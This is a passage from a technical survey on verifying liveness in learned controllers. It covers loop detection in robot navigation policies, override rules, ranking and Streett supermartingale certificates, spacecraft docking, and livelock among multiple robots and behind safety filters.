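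Without a map, they could not state "the robot eventually reaches the target" as a query, so they looked for loops in which the robot turns forever without moving forward. They used one query to find a robot that alternates between right and left turns, which takes two copies of the network. They used two others to find a robot that keeps turning in the same direction. Each turn is 30°, so a full circle takes twelve copies. Neighbouring sensors are also 30° apart, so each turn shifts six of the seven readings over by one sensor, which makes the constraints between the copies easy to write.

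These patterns cover every way a deterministic policy without memory can turn on the spot forever in an unchanging scene. The robot can face only twelve directions. If it never reverses, it turns full circle. If it turns right and then immediately left, it is back in a direction from which it already turned right, so it alternates from then on.

| Training algorithm | Policies that can alternate forever | Full-circle queries that found a loop |
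|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 of 260 | 44.8% |
| Reinforce | 145 of 260 | 30.7% |
| PPO | 214 of 260 | 12.4% |

In total, 619 of the 780 policies (79%) could get stuck alternating, despite their high success rates in training. The two-step queries usually took minutes and the twelve-step queries a few hours. The percentages for full circles exclude queries that failed or reached the 12-hour limit, as 9.6% of all queries in the study did.

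The reward may have contributed to these loops. The robot earned a reward for getting closer to the target, lost 0.001 per step, and received 1 for arriving and −1 for a collision. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, turning on the spot forever adds up to a penalty of 0.1, so the reward penalized livelock much less than a collision.

More training sometimes brought the loops back. Amir and colleagues compared policies from five stages of each training run and counted how often a policy without full-circle loops was followed by one with them. They found 21 such cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO.

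They discarded every policy that failed a loop query or one of three collision queries, which left two of the 780, both trained with PPO. One needed twice as much free space as the other before moving forward. Tests on a physical robot confirmed that policies the method had rejected were flawed.

A policy can pass the queries and still never reach its target. A robot that endlessly circles an obstacle would pass, because it moves forward. The researchers also counted an action only if the network scored it clearly above the alternatives, so the queries could miss loops with a narrower margin. But a loop that the queries find may occur only with a rare arrangement of obstacles. In one of the researchers' examples, adding a single obstacle to the robot's left changed the network's input enough for the robot to leave the loop and reach the target.

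Reinforce and PPO normally produce policies that choose actions at random according to learned probabilities. Amir and colleagues made these policies deterministic, which can create loops that random choices would break. For a policy that does choose at random, their method can show that it may violate a requirement, but not how likely this is. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) address that question using models in which each transition has a range of probabilities. They use these models to derive guarantees about the policy's behaviour.

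### Override rules

A designer who finds a loop can retrain the policy, choose another one, or add a rule that overrides its decisions. Katz (2020), in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, proposed a rule for Custard that blocks an output once the network has chosen it three times in a row, so the controller has to do something else. The rule was a precaution, since the 2019 study had not found any case of Custard getting stuck.

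Forcing a different action does not guarantee progress. A Turtlebot that alternates between left and right never gives the same output twice in a row, so the rule would never apply. If the robot keeps turning left, the rule blocks the fourth left turn, but the network's next-ranked action may be a right turn. The robot would then repeat a cycle of three left turns and one right turn without getting anywhere. Applied to Aurora, the rule would interrupt the repeated reductions without ensuring that the rate rises. A better rule would measure progress, such as the distance to the target, and force an action known to help.

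*Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules* (2023) applies override rules to Aurora and the Turtlebot, mostly for safety. Rules for liveness also need memory, because they depend on how long the system has gone without progress. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026), REGUARD protects learned network controllers with rules that it checks only against the current state. Such rules can respond to a long delay only if the state records it. For example, Aurora's inputs cover ten measurements, so a rule without memory could detect ten bad measurements in a row but not a hundred.

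### From "eventually" to a deadline

A rule that intervenes after n steps without progress replaces "eventually" with a deadline. The requirement becomes "never go more than n steps without progress or an intervention". Like other requirements with deadlines, this is a safety property, so software can enforce it while the system runs. Enforcing "eventually" itself would require detecting that progress will never come.

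In a finite deterministic system, the deadline can be long enough to exclude no acceptable run. Suppose the policy and its environment together have N states. A run that takes N steps without progress has repeated a state, so it is in a loop and will never make progress. A deadline of N steps therefore rejects every livelocked run and no others, although N may be enormous.

This equivalence no longer holds when outcomes depend on chance. The data link is up with probability 0.1 in each step, so no deadline is certain to be met. A limit of 50 steps would expire in about 0.5% of waits even though nothing is wrong. The designer has to weigh these unnecessary interventions against the time lost in a real livelock.

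Katz also describes a variant that needs no fixed deadline because it blocks repeated outputs at random. If it blocks a repeated output with probability 0.1 at each step, the controller stays stuck on that output for ten more steps on average, and the probability that it stays stuck forever is zero. The rule still guarantees only that the output will change.

### Programs that plan for unfinished tasks

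An earlier choice that looked harmless can also cause liveness to fail, and a rule that waits for a lack of progress may then intervene too late. *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* (Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss, 2024) gives an example from behavioural programming, in which developers write each requirement as a separate small program. Before every event, each program specifies which events it requests and which it blocks. A central engine then picks any event that at least one program requests and none blocks.

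In the example, the engine schedules trains at a level crossing. Passenger trains may come at any time, while three freight trains and three maintenance trains must each come eventually. A later requirement is that a maintenance train must pass between any two freight trains. If the engine happens to send all three maintenance trains first and then a freight train, the second freight train has to wait for another maintenance train, but no program requests one. The result is starvation, even though each choice was allowed: passenger trains keep passing forever while two freight trains wait.

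Yaacov and colleagues let developers mark a state as "must finish" when its program still has something to do. They call a run live if no program stays in such states forever. The engine must choose events that keep a live run possible, so it does not use up the maintenance trains too early. Developers can therefore require that something eventually happens without setting a deadline, but the engine has to look ahead.

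They propose two ways of doing so. One translates the program into a type of Büchi automaton and computes suitable runs from it. The other translates it into an MDP with rewards for liveness, so that reinforcement learning can choose the events. The second method can handle programs with too many states to list. However, when a neural network learns the choices only approximately, it is again unclear whether the trained policy avoids starvation.

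### How much verification covers liveness

Much of the work on verifying learned policies concerns safety. Of the ten requirements that Eliyahu and colleagues tested on three systems, five were safety properties, three were liveness properties and two were bounded liveness. All four requirements for the job scheduler DeepRM concerned single decisions, such as whether it starts a job when resources are free. Kazak and colleagues had named "never starves a job" as a typical liveness property of such a scheduler, but neither group tested it.

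*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) groups the properties studied into safety, such as avoiding collisions; robustness to noise or attacks; and reachability, such as completing a task. Liveness thus appears mainly as reachability, which corresponds to the temporal-logic formula F goal. A policy can satisfy this formula by reaching the goal once and then making no further progress, so reachability does not cover a requirement to keep serving several clients indefinitely.

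Policy size is another obstacle. Aurora's network has 48 neurons, and each Turtlebot policy has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Manganaris and colleagues report that many verification tools still handle only fairly small networks with simple architectures, and that advanced robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which most current tools cannot analyse.

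## Certificates that prove progress, 2024 to 2026

Ranking functions avoid the long chains of network copies that k-induction needs when progress is slow. A ranking function gives each state a non-negative number that falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the robot reaches its goal. The number cannot fall forever, so the robot must arrive. For the robot that moves 5 cm per step, the remaining distance is a ranking function if every step reduces it by 5 cm, which a verifier can check with a single copy of the network.

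### From ranking functions to supermartingales

Suppose a robot's policy takes it from the office to the kitchen, from the kitchen to the hall, and from the hall to its charging dock. If these four places have the values 3, 2, 1 and 0, the value falls by 1 at each step, so three comparisons prove that the robot reaches the dock from every room. If the policy led from the hall back to the kitchen, the kitchen would need a higher value than the hall, and the hall a higher value than the kitchen. No numbers satisfy both conditions, so a policy in livelock has no ranking function.

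The fixed minimum excludes cases such as the robot that halves its distance at every step and never arrives.

Now suppose each move succeeds with probability 1/2 and a failed move puts the robot back in the office. No function can fall at every step, because the robot sometimes goes back, but the values in this table fall by 1 per move on average.

| Room | Value | Next value after success | Next value after failure | Average next value |
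|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 14 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Kitchen | 12 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Hall | 8 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

The value only needs to decrease on average. Suppose it starts at V and falls by at least ε on average at each step before the goal, and let N be the expected number of such steps among the first n. The expected value after n steps is then at most V − εN. Since the value cannot be negative, N is at most V/ε for every n. The expected time to reach the goal is therefore also at most V/ε, which is 14 steps for a run starting at the office, and the probability of never arriving is zero.

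Such a function is called a ranking supermartingale (a supermartingale is a random quantity that never rises on average). *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* shows that, for a fixed policy in a finite environment, such a function exists exactly when the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state. This includes states the robot never enters, so a pit in an unused corner of the building would rule out a certificate. Later certificates avoid this problem by applying only within a region the robot cannot leave.

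### Recurrence and persistence

Reaching a goal once is the simplest liveness requirement. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, extended the method to requirements about what happens infinitely often. They use Streett pairs, each made up of two sets of states, A and B. A run satisfies the pair if it visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. For GF b, A contains all states and B contains the states where b holds. For FG a, A contains the states where a fails and B is empty.

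Their certificate, a Streett supermartingale, is a non-negative function V with two positive constants, ε and M. Its expected next value must be

- at most V − ε in states that belong to A but not to B,
- at most V + M in states that belong to B,
- at most V in all other states.

Every visit to A outside B thus lowers the value on average, and only visits to B can raise it. If a run kept visiting A forever but stopped visiting B, the value would eventually become negative. Abate and colleagues turn this intuition into a proof using a 1971 convergence theorem by Robbins and Siegmund.

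For the server that alternates between its two clients, V can count the steps before the accepting transition. It falls from 3 to 0 in steps of 1, and the accepting transition then raises it back to 3. The conditions hold with ε = 1 and M = 3. Under "always A", the state (*free*, *B due*) leads back to itself without acceptance, so its value would have to be lower than itself, which is impossible.

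This certificate proves more than GF requires. Each step outside B lowers the value by at least ε on average, and each visit to B raises it by at most M, so in the long run there are on average at most M/ε other steps per visit, which is three for the server. The server whose gaps between B's jobs grow without limit has no certificate of this form, because no fixed M could offset those gaps.

### Every omega-regular requirement

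A deterministic Streett automaton has one or more Streett pairs and accepts the runs that satisfy all of them. These automata can express every omega-regular property. The designer forms the product of the automaton with the environment and the policy, then finds one Streett supermartingale for each pair. Because the automaton is deterministic, it adds no choices that the proof must account for.

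The designer also needs a supporting invariant, a set of product states that contains the starting state and that the system can never leave. The conditions on V then need to hold only within this set.

An example from Abate and colleagues shows why a pair has to combine two conditions. A process starts at 0 and randomly chooses once whether to run through the positive numbers or the odd negative numbers. The requirement is that x is even infinitely often or stays negative from some time on. This holds with probability 1, but each half holds only with probability 1/2, so earlier rules that proved recurrence or persistence separately could not establish it. If A is the numbers from 0 up and B is the even numbers, a function that equals 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even numbers is a valid certificate. Its value falls after every odd number and rises after every even one on the positive side, and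 stays at 1 on the negative side.

### Deriving a policy together with its proof

Abate and colleagues construct a policy together with a proof that it meets the requirement, rather than training the policy first and checking it afterwards. In this approach, called deductive synthesis, the designer fixes the general form of the policy, the invariant and the certificate, for example as linear formulas with unknown coefficients. A solver then looks for coefficients that satisfy all the conditions at once.

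In their worked example, a number x starts at 100, and at each step the controller multiplies it by κ while a disturbance shifts it by up to 0.1 in either direction. x must never fall below −1 and must eventually stay between −1 and 1 forever. Setting κ = 0.5 meets this requirement. While x is at least 1, the certificate is x + 1, which falls on average by x/2, and so by at least 0.5. The invariant excludes values below −0.2 and, once x has settled, values above 0.9.

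The table shows eight of their 11 case studies.

| System | Requirement | What the solver found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or negative numbers | GF(x even) ∨ FG(x < 0) | Certificate | 0.09 s |
| Random walk | FG(x ≤ 10) | Certificate, invariant | 1.16 s |
| Random walk | GF(x > 100) | Certificate, invariant | 1.49 s |
| Room temperature | Eventually stay within 3 degrees of the target | Certificate, invariant, policy | 4.11 s |
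| Room temperature | GF(x ≤ 30) ∧ G(x ≤ 60) | Certificate, invariant | 28.93 s |
| Room temperature | G safe ∧ (GF cold → GF hot) | Certificate, invariant, policy | 28.58 s |
| The same, with a safety override and a known invariant | G safe ∧ (GF cold → GF hot) | Certificate, policy | 4.64 s |
| Controller with one bit of memory | GF(x ≤ 0) → GF(x ≥ 100) | Certificate, invariant, policy | 16.73 s |

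All these requirements concern a single number, such as a temperature or the position of a random walk. The policies are also far simpler than neural networks. If no certificate of the chosen form exists, the solver finds nothing, even if some policy would meet the requirement.

A proof does not guarantee that the policy does what the designer intended. For the last requirement in the table, the solver found a controller that adds 56 per step until x exceeds 112, lets x drift down to about 102 and then starts adding again. The designer might have expected x to swing between 0 and 100, but if the disturbances are small, x never returns to 0 and the formula still holds.

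### Lower bounds on the probability

A Streett supermartingale proves that a requirement holds with probability 1, so it cannot certify a policy that succeeds with probability 0.9, which may be the best that the environment allows. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) handles such a policy with two proofs. One shows that the system probably stays in some region forever, and the other shows that runs which stay there satisfy the requirement with probability 1.

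The first proof uses a non-negative function V₀ that is at least 1 outside the region and never rises on average inside it. The probability of ever leaving the region is then at most the starting value of V₀. For the server whose controller first attempts a repair that works with probability 0.9, V₀ can be 0.1 before the repair, 0 after a successful one and 1 after a failed one. The average after the repair is still 0.1, so the server stays in the region with probability at least 0.9. Within the region, the certificate for alternation proves that both clients get service for ever. V₀ and this certificate together prove that the controller satisfies the requirement with probability at least 0.9.

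The paper also proves that a suitable region always exists. In a finite system, that region gives the exact satisfaction probability, and in an infinite one, the bound can come as close to the true probability as the designer likes. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025) obtain lower bounds differently, by defining their certificate on the product of the system and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, the type that Hahn and colleagues used for learning in 2018. Their software finds the certificates automatically when polynomial inequalities can describe both the system and the controller.

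### Certificates for every correct policy

The server with growing gaps has no Streett supermartingale, although it satisfies GF b. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) give a probabilistic example in which earlier certificates fail for a similar reason. A casino lends money to a gambler who starts with one dollar and wins or loses a dollar on each coin toss. The coin is fair while the gambler is solvent but slightly unfavourable while the gambler is in debt. With probability 1, the gambler eventually falls into debt and stays there. However, the expected time to go from solvency into debt is infinite, because a fair coin allows extremely long winning runs. The earlier certificates imply a finite expected time, so none of them can exist here.

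For each Streett pair, the new method instead has the designer find an absorbing region J outside A, from which the probability of ever returning to A is below some fixed number less than 1. The designer then proves that the system always reaches B or J again with probability 1. Each time a run enters J, it has at least a fixed positive chance of never returning to A, so a run that enters J infinitely often visits A only finitely often, with probability 1. For the casino, A is solvency, B is empty and J is debt. If the chance of winning while in debt is 0.45, a gambler who owes one dollar returns to solvency with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

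To prove that the gambler reaches debt, Abate and Ichtchenko use a weaker condition than an average decrease. The function must not rise on average, and at each step it must have some chance of falling by at least a minimum amount. Both the chance and the amount may shrink as the value grows. The gambler's wealth plus one meets this condition, since a fair coin leaves it unchanged on average and half the time lowers it by 1.

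The resulting proof rules are complete for systems with countably many states. Every policy that satisfies an omega-regular requirement with probability 1 therefore has a certificate. For the server with growing gaps, the number of steps until B's next job is enough. If the satisfaction probability is below 1, certificates can prove lower bounds arbitrarily close to it. Completeness does not provide a way to find these certificates, and Abate and Ichtchenko leave automation to future work. They also leave open whether the rules can be complete for continuous states, which most robots have, and whether the method extends to systems whose policy is not yet fixed.

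### Training a network as a certificate

For a neural policy, simple formulas are often too rigid to serve as certificates, so researchers train a second network to compute V. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Training penalises the network at sampled states where it violates a certificate condition. A solver then searches all states for any violation. If it finds one, the counterexample is added to the training data and training resumes. If it proves that none exists, the network is a valid certificate, regardless of how it was trained.

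Some groups skip the solver and rely on the number of violations falling as the data grows. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) points out that such methods cannot guarantee that the learned certificate is valid. However, the solver needs a complete model of the environment, because it must account for everywhere each state can lead.

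Very high probabilities are difficult to prove for a separate reason. If a non-negative quantity never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches λ times its starting value is at most 1/λ. To prove that a robot has at most a one-in-a-million chance of entering a forbidden region, a certificate based on this bound must be at least a million times larger there than at the start. That range is hard for a neural network to represent, but the certificate's natural logarithm only has to rise by about 14. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) uses logarithmic certificates to verify that neural policies reach a target while avoiding forbidden states, with required probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

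### Docking a spacecraft

In the most detailed study of liveness for a trained controller, by Mandal and colleagues, a small spacecraft has to dock with a larger one. Its state consists of four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The liveness requirement is that the smaller craft eventually enters a square 0.7 metres wide around the larger one. A safety requirement sets a maximum speed, which is lower at close range. The equations of motion are known and deterministic.

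Their first proof used a ranking function. They checked that within some number of steps k, either the spacecraft's distance to the target or its speed falls by a minimum amount. They included speed because a spacecraft that is drifting away has to brake before it can approach, so the distance sometimes grows. Speed cannot fall forever, so the spacecraft must at some point move towards its target.

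The original controller failed this check. In one counterexample, it steadily moved away from the target and turned round only after many steps. Mandal and colleagues changed the reward to favour direct approaches, shrank the two hidden layers from 256 neurons each to 20, and started training runs within 5 metres of the target instead of 150. The new controller passed for all positions within 25 metres along each axis and velocities of up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction. The verifier split these states into 71 regions and needed values of k between 1 and 12. Verification took under two seconds for the median region and about 72 minutes for the slowest. The hardest regions were close to the target.

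This result does not prove that the spacecraft docks. A craft that swings back and forth past its target forever, fast when near and slow when far away, also passes the check, because its speed falls on the way out and its distance from the target falls on the way back. Mandal and colleagues note that a second property is missing, that a spacecraft moving towards the target keeps getting closer, and leave its verification to future work.

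A trained certificate closed this gap. Mandal and colleagues trained the controller together with a network V that had to meet four conditions, for some constants α > β ≥ γ and ε > 0:

- V is at least γ everywhere.
- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

The certificate's value starts at β or below and only falls until docking, so the spacecraft never enters an unsafe state. It also docks within about (β − γ)/ε steps, since the value cannot fall below γ. The first few iterations trained only the certificate, because an untrained one would have guided the controller erratically. The verifier Marabou then searched for violations, and training gave its counterexamples extra weight. The resulting controller provably satisfies both the safety and liveness requirements.

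### False loops on a grid

Mandal and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem to a graph search. They divided positions and velocities into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could reach the second in one step. If the graph had no cycles and no paths out of the covered area, every run would reach the goal.

The search kept finding cycles, and dividing the cells further only led to longer ones. It also found a path out of the covered area from every cell. These paths were artefacts of the grid, because an arrow requires only one suitable state in a cell. A path can therefore enter a cell at one state and leave it from another, which no real spacecraft can do. In one such path, the spacecraft approached for three steps and then jumped to a cell where it was moving away.

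Slow movement makes this problem hard to avoid. A spacecraft that moves 10 cm per step towards its goal crosses a one-metre cell in about ten steps, so most states in the cell lead to another state in the same cell, and the graph contains a loop there. Cells narrower than 10 cm would remove this loop, but a spacecraft that is turning round can move less than a cell's width per step, however narrow the cells are. The researchers tried to exclude such loops by using very narrow velocity ranges around zero, but false paths through several cells remained, and they gave up the method. A certificate avoids the problem because it compares each state with that state's own successor.

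### The number of dimensions

The docking spacecraft has only four state variables, while a walking robot has dozens. Dividing each variable into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells for two variables, 100 million for four and 10²⁴ for twelve. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports that solvers also scale worse as the number of variables grows, and that approximate solvers may return false counterexamples, which prolong training. It cites a 2025 study of continuous-time systems in which all the examples had two dimensions.

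Checking a certificate on random samples can avoid this growth. Some sampling methods still need exponentially more samples as the number of variables grows, but for others the sample count does not depend on the number of variables. Their guarantee is weaker, however, because it holds only with high probability.

### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already computes functions that resemble certificates. Suppose the robot in the four rooms receives a reward of −1 for every step before it reaches the dock. Without discounting, the value of each room is the negative of the expected number of remaining steps, which gives −14, −12 and −8. Reversing the signs gives the values of the ranking supermartingale.

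In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove that if a policy satisfies an omega-regular requirement with probability 1, its value function under a suitable reward encodes a Streett supermartingale. The theorem covers finite, countably infinite and continuous state spaces, but the experiments use finite MDPs.

The theorem concerns the exact value function, but a learner has only an estimate. For the robot, the estimate can be quite rough, provided that its values are non-negative after the change of sign and the two sides of the Bellman equation differ by less than some fixed number below 1 in every state. Each step then still lowers the value on average by a fixed amount. The penalty of 1 for every step also removes the false solutions that undiscounted values can have in a livelock, because a state that leads only to itself would need a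 value equal to that same value plus 1. But someone still has to check the estimate in every state, which again requires a model.

### When the model is missing or wrong

A designer without a model can estimate one from samples and compute a certificate for it, but the certificate may not hold in the real environment. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* gives a sufficient condition for it to hold. Let B be the longest expected time to the target in the estimated model and η the sum of all errors in the transition probabilities. In the estimated model, the certificate's value falls by 1 per step on average. The errors change the expected next value by at most Bη, so the certificate remains valid in the real environment if Bη is below 1.

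In the four rooms, B is 14, so knowing each of the three success probabilities to within 0.01 is enough. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the values 14, 12 and 8 remain a certificate as long as every move succeeds with a probability above 3/7, or about 0.43.

The certificate remained valid for all seven small models tested, although the condition failed for three of them. The most extreme case had 100 states and an expected time of about 10,667 steps. With η = 0.01, Bη was about 107, but the certificate still fell by at least 0.958 per step.

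However, the designer does not know in advance how small η has to be. For a known p_min, the paper derives a sample size sufficient to produce a valid certificate with high probability. This sample size grows with D/(p_min/2)ᴰ, where D is the greatest number of steps on any shortest path to the target. With D = 20 and p_min = 0.1, this expression is about 2 × 10²⁷. It is an open question whether such rapid growth is unavoidable.

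Even a good model can become wrong after deployment, for example when a motor wears out or traffic changes. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) presents the first method for checking a certificate while the system runs. The monitor needs no model of the new environment, only the certificate and a single stream of observed states. It tests whether the certificate's value falls on average as it should, and raises an alarm when there is enough statistical evidence that the certificate is invalid. The certificate's condition concerns single steps, so a finite record can provide evidence against it, but not against the "eventually" requirement itself.

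A system can trigger an alarm without being in livelock. If the robot's moves succeed with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, the average next value from the hall is 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, which is above 8, so the certificate is invalid. The robot still reaches the dock with probability 1, but takes about 24 steps from the office on average instead of 14. The absence of an alarm does not prove the certificate is valid either, because the stream contains no evidence about states the system has not visited.

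## Livelock and starvation among robots and in schedulers, 2019 to 2026

A certificate or a loop search covers one policy in an environment with fixed rules. When several robots share a building, each robot's environment includes the other robots' policies. A policy that always reaches its goal when the other robots are parked may never reach it when they are moving.

### Two robots in a corridor

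Suppose a corridor has a north lane and a south lane, and two robots meet head-on in the south lane. Each robot drives on if the way ahead is free and changes lanes otherwise. This rule gets a robot past a parked one after one lane change. But when both robots follow it, they both move to the north lane, block each other again, move back, and repeat this forever.

A more sophisticated rule would also fail if it is deterministic and produces mirrored moves from mirrored views. Reflecting the scene east to west only swaps the robots, and under such a rule every later scene has the same symmetry. The robots must be in different lanes to pass, which would break the symmetry, so they never pass.

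Robots often follow identical rules because developers train a single network and copy it to every robot. Training on the experience of all the robots speeds up learning, but sharing a network also makes them respond alike.

A convention such as keeping to the right solves the problem with little overhead. An eastbound robot's right is south and a westbound robot's right is north, so the robots end up in different lanes. But if the corridor has only one lane and a single passing bay, one robot has to enter the bay while the other drives on, so they need another way to choose different actions.

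### Randomness, priority and memory

Randomness is the simplest way to break the livelock. If two blocked robots each change lanes with probability 1/2, exactly one of them does so in half of all rounds, so they need two rounds on average. The probability that they block each other forever is zero. But a trained policy may be much less random. If each robot changes lanes with probability 0.999, exactly one does so in only about 0.2% of rounds, and the expected time rises to about 500 rounds.

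Larger groups make this harder. If ten robots wait at a doorway and each enters with probability 1/2, exactly one enters in about 1% of rounds. Random moves also lead robots off good paths when nothing is blocking them.

Priority resolves the corridor case in one round because the lower-ranked robot gives way, but it can cause starvation. If higher-ranked robots keep arriving at a doorway, a lower-ranked one waits forever. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, replace fixed ranks with a matrix that describes how strongly each robot yields to each of the others. They derive conditions on this matrix and on the robots' ordinary controller that exclude deadlock.

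Memory lets robots take turns, so that the one that yielded last time goes first next time. But memory alone does not break the symmetry between identical robots. If each counts three failed attempts and then tries something new, both will try it at the same moment. Their memories have to differ, or a central planner has to compare them.

*Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) describes livelock in a planner that uses priority inheritance. When a robot needs an occupied cell, it passes its priority to the occupant, which then has to move away. A robot already at its goal can block another and get pushed further and further away. In severe cases, two robots keep pushing each other without making progress. The remedy is a table that counts how often each robot has pushed every other robot, which for 1,000 robots has a million entries. If the count that triggers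 intervention is set too low, robots in dense traffic often leave their best paths unnecessarily.

### Learned path finding

In multi-agent path finding, each robot on a grid has a start and a goal, and the planner must find paths on which no two robots collide. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2025) combines a neural network with a search algorithm called LaCAM. The network, MAGAT+, lets nearby robots exchange messages and learns how much weight to give each message. It is trained to imitate paths from lacam3, a leading planner that does not use learning.

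For each robot, the network ranks the neighbouring cells by how likely the imitated planner would be to choose them. A fast procedure based on priority inheritance then turns these rankings into collision-free moves. Sampling from the network's probabilities would make livelock less likely, but Jain and colleagues found that it also led to poorer moves. They therefore always used the ranking itself, and robots often oscillated between two cells.

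Their detection rule compares each new arrangement of the robots with earlier ones on the same path. It flags a robot if

- the robot has not reached its goal,
- it is in the same cell as in the earlier arrangement,
- the same robots occupy the same neighbouring cells as before.

The comparison goes back only a few steps, with a depth parameter usually below 3. When the rule flags a robot, the search returns to the earlier arrangement, where it moves that robot by favoring cells closer to its goal instead of using the network's output.

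The rule can flag a robot that is sensibly waiting, and it misses a robot that circles a block of four cells, since that loop takes four steps. Neither error prevents the search from finding a solution if one exists. LaCAM guarantees this by exploring alternatives systematically, whatever the rankings are, and Jain and colleagues prove that their rule preserves the guarantee. At each arrangement, the search can stop following the network only once per robot, so the rule can restart the search there only finitely many times.

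The combined method, LaGAT, solved 93.75% of the problems (30 of 32) within 30 seconds on the most crowded version of a map with random obstacles, while lacam3 solved 75% (24 of 32). In most of the other comparisons, success rates were near 100%, and LaGAT's advantage on crowded maps was that it found shorter paths. On large, open maps, its first solutions were slightly worse than lacam3's.

These figures measure the whole method, not the detection rule alone. Jain and colleagues removed one component at a time and found that the rule helped considerably to shorten the paths. The network must also be fast, because the search runs it many times. For 128 robots, MAGAT+ takes at most 5 milliseconds per step, compared with 50 for the smallest version of MAPF-GPT, a competing network.

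Checking for repeated states works less well when robots don't move on a grid. As *db-LaCAM* (2025) points out, a robot may return to the same position with a different orientation, which counts as a new state. The paper's planner instead tracks each robot's estimated distance to the goal. If that distance alternately rises and falls, the planner treats the robot as livelocked and searches over a wider variety of movements, including sideways ones.

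### Warehouse robots that learn to avoid deadlock

Müller tested whether robots can learn to handle deadlocks without such a planner. In the dissertation, Müller distinguishes livelock from oscillation, in which a pattern recurs. A robot that keeps making new evasive manoeuvres is in livelock but is not oscillating.

The test environments are small grids with features that provoke deadlock, such as narrow corridors, warehouse aisles and dead ends. In the main comparison, each of four robots can wait or move in one of four directions. A robot earns 0.5 when it first reaches its goal and loses 1 for each collision. All robots earn 1 when they are all at their goals at the same time, which ends the episode. A robot therefore cannot earn the full reward while another is stuck, so it has a reason to leave its goal and let others pass.

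Müller trained policies with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, and compared them with two conventional planners, MA-A\* and conflict-based search (CBS). MA-A\* searches through combinations of moves for all robots. CBS plans each robot's path separately and replans when paths conflict. The table shows the share of problems each method solved.

| Layout | MA-A\* | CBS | PPO | IMPALA |
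|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with blocks of shelves | 100% | 83% | 96% | 90% |
| The same with dead ends | 23% | 33% | 100% | 88% |
| Warehouse with diagonal aisles | 44% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Production site | 34% | 77% | 97% | 93% |

The learned policies did much better where robots had little room to avoid each other. But the planners had one minute to find a solution, so their failures may reflect slow computation rather than deadlock. At each step, MA-A\* considers up to 5⁴ = 625 combinations of moves for four robots, and almost ten million for ten. The comparison also leaves out faster planners such as lacam3, which Jain and colleagues describe as clearly better than existing purely learned methods.

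The policies trained with four robots still did well with eight. In the warehouse with blocks of shelves, PPO failed completely only with more than 17 robots, compared with 13 for CBS. Transfer to other layouts was weaker. A PPO policy trained only on the production site solved an average of 34.3% of problems across the four layouts. Adding the diagonal warehouse to its training raised this to 57.9%, while adding small conflict scenarios instead lowered it to 9.7%. Müller trained each policy only once, so chance may explain part of these differences.

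In a more detailed simulation, many policies learned to stand still. Two vehicles on single-lane tracks had to supply two processing stations. Each vehicle earned 1 for delivering a finished product and smaller rewards for intermediate steps. It lost 1 for a collision and 0.01 per step for each idle station. A vehicle that never moves scores about −20 if both stations are idle for 1,000 steps. Müller found that many training runs ended near this score and that the best run scored −16.9.

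A collision carried the same penalty as 50 steps with both stations idle, so a vehicle that had not yet learned to deliver products could avoid that penalty by staying put. The vehicles could have moved, so this was not strictly a deadlock. Adding vehicles made the problem worse because parked vehicles also blocked the tracks.

### How a safety filter stops a robot

Instead of penalising collisions, designers can place a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The filter replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. A common choice is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The filter then requires

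dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. With α = 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from an obstacle may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, but at a distance of 10 cm it may approach at only 10 cm per second. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal.

Suppose a round pillar stands exactly between a robot and its goal, and the policy always outputs a motion straight towards the goal. At the pillar's edge, the filter removes any motion towards the pillar. The policy's output has no sideways part, so the robot stops. The policy then receives the same observation and outputs the same motion again. If the robot is slightly to one side, part of the motion runs along the edge, and the robot slides round the pillar.

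Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse such unwanted resting points in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. They assume the controller would always reach its target without the filter. All the unwanted resting points then lie on the safety boundary, where the filter exactly cancels the controller's motion. Choosing a different barrier function for the same safe region, or a different α, does not remove them.

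For systems with two state variables and a bounded obstacle, Mestres and colleagues show that the number of resting points is always odd. A single resting point is a saddle point, like the one at the pillar, and almost any small disturbance pushes the robot away from it. If there are three, one of them is stable and attracts the robot from all nearby states. They also give an example with an indented obstacle in which a stable resting point exists for every controller that would reach the target without a filter.

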